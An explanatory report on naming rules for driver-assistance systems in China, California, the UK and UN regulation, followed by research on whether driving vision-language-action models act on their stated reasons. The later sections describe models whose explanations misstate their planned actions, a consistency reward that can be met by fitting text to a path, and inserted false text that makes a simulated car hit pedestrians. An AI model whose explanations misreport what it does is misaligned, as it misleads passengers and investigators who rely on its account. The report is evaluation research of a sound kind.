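The other concern was unfinished software. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, reported in *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) that makers could no longer test software on customers' cars, or update it remotely, without approval. The February notice, as CMS describes it, is less sweeping. Makers need only file an update that leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, but they need a permit before releasing one that changes those parameters or involves automated driving. They can still send out minor changes quickly, so the rule's reach depends heavily on what counts as minor.

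On 21 April, the car industry's main association and the society of automotive engineers also asked carmakers to avoid ambiguous wording and give functions accurate names, according to Goytia (2025) in *China Urges Accurate Ads for Assisted Driving Tech*.

A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, took longer. The ministry started work on it in 2024, before the crash, and announced the final version on 2 July 2026. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. The standard sets separate requirements for single-lane systems, multi-lane systems, and navigation-assisted systems like NOA. It covers what the car must do, what data it must record, how it communicates with the driver, and how makers instruct and train users. Regulators will check cars through track tests,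 road trials and document reviews, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

Neither summary mentions a list of forbidden names, but City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* predicts that labels like "L2.9" and "quasi-autonomous driving" will lose their selling power. This is plausible because a common standard makes it harder to pass off a Level 2 car as something between levels.

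As of early December 2026, the February 2025 notice and the general advertising rules are in force, and the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. Models already on sale may have longer to comply. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a September 2025 draft would have given them until 2028 for most requirements and until 2029 for those on data recording. The announcements of the final version give only the January date.

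### Whether a name changes what drivers expect

AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. The survey covered only names of this kind, so it cannot show how the names affected that expectation. Many of these people might have expected the same of any modern driver assistance, whatever its name.

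IIHS used a better design. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports its nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. The survey tested five names for Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology* explains that interviewers gave each person two of the names at random, without the brands or any description. They then asked which behaviours would be safe while using the system.

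Of respondents asked about the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take both hands off the wheel. The next highest figure was 33%, for ProPilot Assist, according to Digital Trends. Autopilot also scored highest on the other behaviours, and 6% thought they could doze off while using it. Each name drew about 800 answers, so the gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer people thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was the system that allowed it.

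The survey has two weaknesses. Many people had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot even though the interviewers did not name the brand, so some of the gap may reflect publicity from Tesla or Musk rather than the word itself. Most respondents had also never used a Level 2 system, and Tesla objected at the time that the results did not represent its owners' views.

An experiment for the AAA Foundation avoided both problems by inventing the names and having participants drive. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 participants a short introduction to a Level 2 system before they drove the same vehicle. Half heard the system called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The others heard it called "DriveAssist" and received training that put more emphasis on its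 limits and the driver's responsibility.

The AutonoDrive group had higher expectations of the system. People in this group were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly returned control to them, according to a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020). This result is the most useful one here because it concerns what people did in a car, not only what they said. A driver who took that long to respond in the Anhui crash would have hit the barrier before touching the wheel.

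But the name and the training changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much the name contributed, if anything. The Volvo study had the same problem with its third group. The experiment is therefore better evidence for rules on how makers describe a system as a whole, including in demonstrations and sales talk, than for a list of banned words.

IIHS later surveyed people who used these systems and found nearly the reverse of the order in the telephone survey. Super Cruise users were the most likely to regard phone use, watching videos and driving hands-free as safe, and ProPILOT Assist users the least likely, according to The Autopian. People who had heard only the names rated ProPILOT Assist second highest for driving hands-free. Owners choose their cars, so the groups may have differed from the start, and Super Cruise allows hands-free driving. Even so, the results suggest that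 what a system lets drivers do shapes their habits more than its name does.

### California, the UK and UN Regulation 171

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla had used in its marketing since May 2021, and over a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed the accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

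California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the DMV had accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot", according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. Tesla had already renamed the other product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). On 17 February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would keep its licences.

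The regulator got what it wanted nearly five years after the disputed wording appeared, but the outcome may not be final. Four days earlier, Tesla had asked a court to reverse the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The company argues that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous. This is a serious argument about deception, but it is weaker on safety, because a buyer can read a disclaimer and still be influenced by the name, and other people who drive the car may never see the purchase screen. The AAA Foundation experiment never combined an ambitious name with a strong warning, so it does not settle the point.

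Suing has been harder for buyers than regulatory action was for the DMV, which did not have to show who had read Tesla's claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action over the company's self-driving claims because nothing proved that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware.

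The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws a clearer line and enforces it with criminal law. Businesses commit an offence if they use certain reserved terms to market a vehicle that the government has not authorised as able to drive itself safely. Ministers set the list of terms by regulation, and the government began consulting on it in June 2025. A second offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely, whatever words it uses. Prosecutors would not have to show that the confusion caused a crash. The second offence is more important because a maker can avoid a reserved term by inventing a new one. In 2025 the government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

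UN Regulation 171, under which the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD, applies earlier, when a maker seeks approval to sell a car. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who is not, and it bars makers from misleading customers about what the system can do. An approval authority can therefore examine the name, the warnings and the monitoring together. The United States does not use this approval system.

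According to the Chinese business newspaper 中华工商时报, in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国标发布* (2026), China's standard draws on the UN regulation but covers driver monitoring and what makers must tell users in more detail, and adds track tests with pass conditions. Approval rules like these improve on California's approach because they can correct a poor attention monitor as well as misleading wording. But salespeople and executives can still make misleading claims after approval, so a regulator also needs some power over advertising.

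### Do drivers learn from use instead?

Critics of naming rules can argue that a name matters only for the first few drives, because after a month an owner knows what the car does. Much of the evidence supports part of this. Drivers in the Volvo and Tesla studies changed their behaviour within weeks although the names stayed the same, and the differences between Super Cruise and ProPILOT users are hard to explain by the systems' names.

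Drivers can also learn useful caution from experience. In the AAA Foundation's earlier study of drivers' experiences, people were less likely to report using the automation when road conditions were riskier. But they also reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they got used to the system.

The objection depends on experience correcting an inflated first impression, which did not happen in the AutonoDrive experiment. Participants generally became more confident after driving, and many of the differences between the groups persisted or grew. The experiment tested only one drive, and a year of ownership might have narrowed these differences. Still, as at Tempe, routine driving may never expose a system's weakness. An SU7 owner could drive for months without meeting a closed carriageway at night.

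A crash in Jiangxi province in October 2025 suggests that changing the wording may achieve little by itself. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service reports that official investigators blamed mainly over-reliance and distraction. The crash happened six months after the meeting on advertising, but the driver could easily have formed expectations before then, and one crash cannot show how many others the restrictions prevented. Comparing crash rates before and after April 2025 would be a better test, but the software, the rules on updates and the number of equipped cars all changed over the same period.

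Naming rules are easy to adopt, and the evidence is good enough to justify them, but it suggests their effect is modest. Drivers won't learn from a ban on the word "autonomous" that the car may detect a barrier only two seconds before reaching it. Training could teach them this, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026) looks at how to develop training that drivers will use. But the person driving the SU7 in Anhui was not its registered owner, so training given to the buyer might never have reached the driver.

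## Driving models that state a reason: do they act on it?

Some newer driving models write a reason for a manoeuvre just before planning it, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." These reasons add to the expectations that drivers form from product names and training before using a car. A stated reason can show a passenger or a crash investigator why the car stopped if it helps determine the path. But if the model would have planned the same path after any other sentence, the reason may sound convincing and be wrong about the cause.

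Several research groups tested in 2026 whether driving models act on the reasons they state, mostly by changing a model's text and checking whether its path changed too. The results varied by model, and in some the meaning of the text hardly affected the path. In Alpamayo-1.5, from the chip maker NVIDIA, the text affected the path enough to create a safety risk, since false text made a simulated car hit a pedestrian.

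### From camera images to a sentence and a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built around a language model that also accepts images. A vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. It takes in two seconds of video from two forward cameras and the car's recent motion. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The language model then writes a short reason, one token at a time, and a planner produces 64 points that cover a little over six seconds of driving.

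Alpamayo does not predict those points directly, because NVIDIA found that sensor noise made raw positions hard to learn from. It predicts an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second, and then calculates the car's speed v and heading θ:

v(next) = v + 0.1a

θ(next) = θ + 0.1κv + 0.005κa

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared would be travelling at 9.8 metres per second a tenth of a second later. The positions are calculated from the speeds and headings.

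The model draws its text from p(text | scene) and its path from p(path | text, scene). Because the planner still has the scene images after the model writes its reason, it can learn to plan from the images alone, and the path need not depend on the text.

### Three ways to connect the text to the planner

AutoVLA generates its reasoning first and then, in the same sequence, action tokens from a fixed list of physical movements. The model therefore generates each movement with the reasoning in its context.

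Alpamayo has a separate trajectory generator, which NVIDIA calls an action expert. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into accelerations and curvatures. At each step it uses the language model's stored internal results for the images, the car's motion and the written reason.

In ORION, the language model answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then passes the planner a planning token, a list of numbers that summarises its internal state. The planner does not receive the written answers.

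The audits described below ran published versions of these research models on recorded footage or in a simulator. NVIDIA also reports urban road tests of Alpamayo-R1, in which the model took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan. None of the audits tested Autopilot, BlueCruise, Tesla's FSD or Xiaomi's NOA, which customers use on public roads, so the error rates below do not apply to those systems.

### What developers gain from reasoning text

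NVIDIA argues that a written reason lets a model consider alternatives before acting, gives people something to read, and gives other software something to check. It also gives developers more to reward in training.

NVIDIA reports substantial driving gains from training a model to state reasons. It trained versions of one model to produce a path alone, a path with short action labels such as "gentle decelerate", or a path with a full reason. Each version predicted six paths per scene, and NVIDIA measured how far the best one was from the human driver's path. On difficult scenes, the average distance was 0.994 metres for paths alone, 0.928 with action labels and 0.868 with full reasons. The total improvement was about 12%, roughly half of it from the labels. On ordinary scenes, full reasons improved the result by about 5%. Scoring the best of six paths is generous, since a car can drive only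 one, but NVIDIA also reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation.

These results do not show that the model uses its reasons while driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians and traffic lights may teach a network to detect what matters, which would improve its paths even if the planner later ignored the text.

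NVIDIA tried to make the text and the path agree by adding a consistency reward in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Software converts the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended actions from the text. The model scores 1 if both the speed and the steering match, and 0 if either differs or the software cannot interpret the text. The reward also covers the quality of the reasoning and the path. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this stage raised consistency by 37%.

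The weakness of the reward is that a model can score 1 either by planning a path that follows from its text or by writing text that fits a path it would have planned anyway.

Foutter and colleagues looked at whether better paths came with better reasons. An annotator compared Alpamayo's written reasons before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. The comparison is small and the researchers call the link inconclusive, but it doesn't support using a model's driving score in place of a test of its explanations.

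### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the text and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They let each model write its reasoning, edited it, and had the model plan again from the edited text with the same images and the same random seed. They used five edits:

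- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with an equal number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap inserts the decision from a different scene.
- Negate reverses the decision with a fixed template, so that a reason to stop becomes a statement that the road is clear.
- Mistake has another language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.

The researchers measured how far each edit T moved the path in a scene s. This movement, m, is the average distance between matching points on the path planned from the edited text and the path planned from the model's own text.

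A model might react to any new wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had the reason paraphrased, and subtracted the movement that the paraphrase caused:

Δ_T(s) = m_T(s) − m_paraphrase(s)

Suppose changing the meaning of a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres, and a paraphrase that keeps its meaning moves the path by 0.3 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is the difference, 0.6 metres. A negative difference means the paraphrase moved the path further.

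For comparison, the researchers blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. The table gives the averages in metres. DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 events) are sets of recorded driving.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Mistake | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
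| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

When the researchers rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's decision, its path moved 0.639 metres more than it did after a paraphrase. That difference is 19.5% of the 3.28 metres the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

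The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed. They seem to depend much more on having some text in the usual place than on what it says. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, while each of the three false decisions moved the path at least about half a metre more than paraphrasing did.

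Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. The table supports this for AutoVLA and ORION, but Alpamayo-1.5's 19.5% is harder to interpret. Removing the cameras takes away the model's view of the road, so even a planner that followed its text perfectly might move much less when the text changes from a right nudge to a left one than when the cameras are removed. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its final point 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing the text did, more than half the width of a typical lane.

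A better scale would be the distance between a path that correctly carries out the original decision and one that correctly carries out the edited decision, which might be a metre for a nudge and tens of metres for a stop. The study's measure also ignores direction, so it shows that a path moved but not whether it moved as the new text required. Comparing the effects of different edits on the same model avoids the problem of scale and is the most useful part of the study.

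### Removing the object that the reason mentions

An explanation can also fail because the object it cites had no influence. If a model writes that it is moving over for a truck, removing the truck should change both the text and the path. Manalu and colleagues identified the object in each model's reason, marked it in every relevant camera frame and used image-editing software to erase it and its shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects mentioned by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The models then wrote new reasons and planned new paths for the edited scenes.

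None of the new reasons cited the missing object, which shows that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed almost the same. The study does not report how often this happened.

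### Left, right and the end of the path

The researchers also checked the models' unedited output. For scenes with a stated move to the left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) on the other dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), close to the 50% expected by chance.

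A path's endpoint is a poor measure of the manoeuvres Alpamayo's text often describes. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, and a nudge across the line as a brief crossing after which the car returns to its lane. A car can swing left around a parked van and be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, so whether its last point is slightly to the left or right is weak evidence of which way it swung. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only one centimetre apart, as would be expected if most cars had returned to the centre.

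Bends cause a larger error. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 9 metres to one side of its original heading, much farther than any nudge would move it. A car that nudges left on a right-hand bend would still end up well to the right of that heading. The study describes no correction for the shape of the road.

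AutoVLA's "left" and "right" endpoints on DriveLM were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements concerned turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good measure. The difference between 93% and 46% may therefore come partly from the manoeuvres the two models described, so it does not prove that Alpamayo's stated direction is meaningless. It would be fairer to measure the largest sideways movement from the lane centre soon after the statement. The text-editing test avoids the problem with bends because it compares two paths on the same road.

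### When false text steers the car

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) measured how far ahead the car planned to travel, which can show whether a changed reason lengthens or shortens the plan. The researchers put the models on an empty street in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replaced their reasoning. When the text described a pedestrian ahead, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to travel 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds. A stopped car in the text shortened the plan by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Putting the model's own words back through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause these effects.

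The small changes added up as the car drove. After 5.9 seconds of text about a car that was not there, Alpamayo-1.5 was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. ORION also reacted to its text, but not to the meaning. One of its own reasons for braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and a string that repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

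Without these edits, ORION would have seemed more likely than Alpamayo-1.5 to act on its stated reasons. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its motion in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance, while Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% in one situation. ORION's text and path agreed because both responded to the same images. Alpamayo's often disagreed near an obstacle because its text still called for braking when the car was already moving very slowly. Agreement between words and motion is therefore not enough to show that the words influenced the motion.

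Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether text could override what the cameras showed. They put an obstacle on the road and continually inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the false text, Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

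Each condition had only four runs, and Alpamayo was trained on real video, not the simulator's images. A model that has trouble interpreting unfamiliar images will probably rely more on its text, so the researchers treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. ORION did not have this disadvantage because it was trained on data from CARLA. The direction of Alpamayo's response is more reliable than its size, since Manalu and colleagues also found that the text's meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5's output on real footage of the kind it was designed for.

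The experiment shows a risk of faithful explanations. If the text helps steer the car, an error in the text can cause a crash. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian in the car's lane, 17% to 19% of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons mentioned things that were not there. On one empty suburban road, its reasons mentioned imaginary speed bumps and animals, and the car failed to reach the end in all four attempts. It completed the route each time the researchers replaced those reasons with an instruction to accelerate. False text of this kind does not endanger the driving of a model like ORION, but ORION's text is of little use for explaining what the car did.

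These results also bear on NVIDIA's consistency reward. Both teams tested the published Alpamayo-R1 model, which had not been through reinforcement learning, although the paper of the same name describes that training. Alpamayo-1.5 had been through it, and false text affected its planned distance three to five times as much. The reward may well have strengthened the link between the model's stated reasons and its driving. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the training stage as the only difference. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

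### The say-do gap

The agreement between words and plans is still worth measuring, because a model whose text contradicts its own plan has failed as an explainer whatever the cause. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, call the share of moments at which this happens the say-do gap:

SD = (1/N) Σ 1[Φ(a_t) ≠ d_t]

Here N is the number of moments, d_t is the decision stated at moment t, and a_t is the trajectory planned at that moment. The rule Φ converts a trajectory into one of four decisions. A trajectory that ends at less than 0.5 metres per second counts as stopping. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating, and anything else counts as keeping speed. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when the stated decision differs from the one derived from the trajectory, and 0 when they match. For example, it equals 1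 if the stated decision is to keep speed but the planned trajectory takes the car from 5 to 7 metres per second.

The researchers applied this to MindDrive, a model that chooses one of seven speed instructions, each of which selects a candidate path. Across 219 simulated routes, its stated decision differed from its planned path at 83.5% of moments. On one route, a pedestrian was crossing as the car turned. In five successive frames, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but the planned path had the car accelerating. The car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames. Keeping a steady speed might not have prevented the collision, but anyone relying on the text would not have expected the car to speed up.

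The 83.5% figure depends partly on how one interprets "maintain". In about three-quarters of the conflicts, MindDrive stated that it would maintain a speed while planning to accelerate. A slow-moving car has to accelerate before it can maintain a moderate speed, and Nguyen and colleagues count such statements as an intention to accelerate when a car is below 5 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues also report a coarser comparison that avoids this ambiguity by considering only whether the car will yield, by stopping or slowing. The gap then falls to 19.8%.

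That result looks much better, but the text and the plan would often agree by chance because usually neither involves yielding. The researchers corrected for this and found that the two still disagreed 84% as often as unrelated outputs would. The headline figure may overstate the number of real contradictions, but MindDrive's text is a poor guide to its plan by either measure.

MindDrive's text and its planned path conflicted in 66.4% of the frames from recorded test scenes. Judged against the expert driving in those scenes, only the text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts, only the path was wrong in 13%, and both were wrong in 16%. Forcing MindDrive to obey its text would therefore have made it drive worse.

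The training data explains much of this. MindDrive learned from speed instructions that matched the expert's next action in only 40% of frames. Later training rewarded good paths, so it improved the paths but not the words. The choice of words also had little effect on where the car went, because the candidate paths for different decisions ended only half a metre apart on average.

Zhang and colleagues list *Is VLA reasoning faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) among studies that found that the reasoning of such models was often not grounded in the scene or only weakly connected to the path.

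### Tying the decision to the path

Commit2Drive, the model that Zhang and colleagues built, starts from MindDrive's design and changes both the data and the connection between the language model and the planner. It works as follows:

1. Software applies Φ to the next three seconds of the expert's driving and writes the training label from the result, for example "stop within 16 m". The label cannot contradict the path, because it comes from the path.
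2. For the same scene, the software creates alternative versions of the expert's path with different speeds, one for each other decision that is physically possible. It discards those that would hit other traffic or break a traffic rule.
3. When the model drives, its object detectors produce short factual sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego." These rule out some decisions, such as accelerating at that light.
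4. The language model chooses one of the remaining decisions and a target, which is a stopping distance or a final speed. The researchers call this pair a commitment.
5. A lookup table converts the commitment and the current speed into a numerical code and a rough speed profile. The planner uses these to generate the path.
6. In training, the planner has to produce the right path for every permitted decision in a scene. It incurs a penalty if Φ assigns its path to a different decision or if the path misses the target.

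The alternative paths in the second step matter most. Ordinary training data contains one correct path per scene, so a planner can learn to produce it from the images and ignore the stated decision. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with such data, a planner that ignores the decision can always score as well as one that uses it. The proof does not depend on the details of their model, so it also helps explain why other VLAs can learn to plan without using their text. When several paths are correct for the same images, the planner needs the decision to determine which one to produce. In one comparison, removing the alternatives from the training data raised the say-do gap from 2% to 25%.

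On the same ten simulated routes, the gap was 1.8% for Commit2Drive and 80.1% for MindDrive. The researchers also forced each model to change its decision, as Manalu and colleagues had done by editing text. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, and MindDrive's in 27% to 30%. The paths for two different decisions ended 8.4 metres apart on average, close to the 8.5 metres between the training examples. This comparison shows how far the path moved relative to how far the decision required it to move, which the camera-blanking test does not measure.

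Driving improved less. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.9% of the benchmark's 220 routes. MindDrive's developers had reported 55.1%, but it completed only 46.6% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own equipment. The training does not guarantee that a plan will match the stated decision. Because Φ is a fixed rule, software in the car could check each plan against the decision and reject any mismatch, but the researchers did not use such a check.

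Commit2Drive's commitment covers only the car's speed, not the reason for it, so a model could state correctly that it will stop and still give the wrong cause. Foutter and colleagues tried to train a model to be consistent at every step, from the scene to its description, justification, decision and path. They built a second model, Pinocchio, to score that consistency and used its scores as a reward. On scenes from Germany, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, against 43.4% for a model trained only to reduce path error, but the path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini model judged the results and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so any blind spot in Gemini would affect both the training and the evaluation.

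They then edited hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in both its text and its path in about three scenes (4.6%), and their own model did so in about five (7.6%). The 1.6-fold improvement the researchers report is therefore a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

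### Why the car still departs from its stated decision

Commit2Drive's text almost always matches its plan, but at 52.4% of moments it does not match what the car goes on to do. This happens because the car makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the beginning of each, so its motion over the next few seconds comes from many plans.

Suppose the model states that it will slow down for a pedestrian and plans to do so. Half a second later the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, and the model decides to accelerate. Each statement matches its own plan, so the say-do gap is zero. But over three seconds the car has sped up, which contradicts the first statement even though the change was correct. A model that switched between braking and accelerating for no good reason would produce the same kind of mismatch, and the 52.4% figure does not distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues'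 training ties each decision to one plan but does not require successive decisions to agree, so they leave the problem to future work.

MindDrive did worse on the same ten routes, with a mismatch of 80.2%. SimLingo, another research model, did much better than either. Across the full benchmark, its running commentary conflicted with its own plan at 49.3% of moments, but with the car's actual motion at only 21.0%. Forcing the commentary to state a different decision changed the path to match only 32% of the time, so the commentary often predicted the car's motion well without controlling it.

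SimLingo's commentary would be more useful than Commit2Drive's record to a passenger who wants to know whether the car is about to brake. A crash investigator would learn more from the record, which shows the decision that shaped the plan at each instant. The investigator would still need the whole sequence of decisions to explain how the car moved.

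## When the car's explanation is wrong: an experiment with 232 people

Passengers can check a car's explanation only against what they see through the windshield. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) had 232 people watch simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly but sometimes gave a wrong account of what it was doing or why. The wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, although the driving was identical.

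### Three versions of the same drive

The researchers made 27 scenes in the CARLA simulator, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They drew on a US government list of situations that commonly lead to crashes, so the scenes included pedestrians stepping into the road, an object falling off the vehicle ahead and a flat tyre at high speed. They later discarded three scenes because the car had made a driving mistake, such as speeding.

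Each scene had three versions that differed only in the explanation, which appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it out. For a car slowing for a pedestrian, they were:

- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

Each participant watched nine scenes online in all three versions, in random order. After each video they gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

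| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant, and the pattern was very consistent across scenes. Even with accurate explanations, most people would have preferred to drive themselves.

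### Why words changed the rating of the driving

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the car's driving fell. But participants were asked about its driving ability, which includes how it would handle situations they had not seen. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misclassified the person, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash, so someone who hears such an error has a reason to expect worse driving in other situations.

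How much a wrong explanation counts against the driving depends on how the car generates it, which passengers have no way of knowing. If the explanation and the trajectory rely on the same perception, an error in one is evidence about the other. If a separate program writes the explanation, or the planner doesn't use the text, the passenger may be judging the driving too harshly.

Participants also seemed to treat the explanation as a clue to what the car might do next. Some of the wrongly stated actions would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out. Confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower for these than for the other wrongly stated actions, and satisfaction with the explanation was 0.46 points lower. The share of people willing to rely on the car did not differ significantly, perhaps because it was already so low.

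The researchers advise designers to get the stated action right before the reason. Some participants' comments support this advice, but the ratings give it little support. After adjusting for differences between people and scenes, a wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and a wrong reason and a wrong action together lowered it by 2.29, so most of the drop came with the wrong reason. The researchers considered a wrong action with a correct reason implausible and did not test it, so the experiment cannot show what a wrong action does by itself.

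### Harm, difficulty, prior trust and expertise

After each accurate version, participants also rated how risky and how difficult the situation would be in real life. The two ratings tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.69) but were linked to reliance on the car in opposite directions. In the statistical model, each extra point of risk went with 0.43 points less comfort, 0.22 points less confidence in the driving and a fall of about 7 percentage points in the share who would rely on the car. Each extra point of difficulty went with a rise of 6 percentage points in that share. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own ability in difficult situations and so prefer to leave the driving to the car.

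A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes with a high risk of harm and more in difficult ones. Comfort in risky scenes may already have been too low to fall much further. But then the effect should have been stronger when both the action and the reason were wrong, and in that version the researchers found no significant effect of risk or difficulty on how much comfort fell. These are the study's least secure results because they rest on only 24 scenes and two closely related ratings.

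People who had more trust in self-driving cars beforehand reported more comfort (a correlation of 0.52) and more confidence in the driving (0.51). Self-rated expertise had weaker correlations with both, at 0.38 and 0.36. Expertise and trust were also correlated, though people who call themselves knowledgeable about self-driving cars may simply like new technology.

Participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not change measurably over the experiment, although two-thirds of the explanations they heard were wrong. The only change was that they felt they understood less well why such cars make their decisions. The errors affected how people judged the car in the experiment much more than their attitude to the technology.

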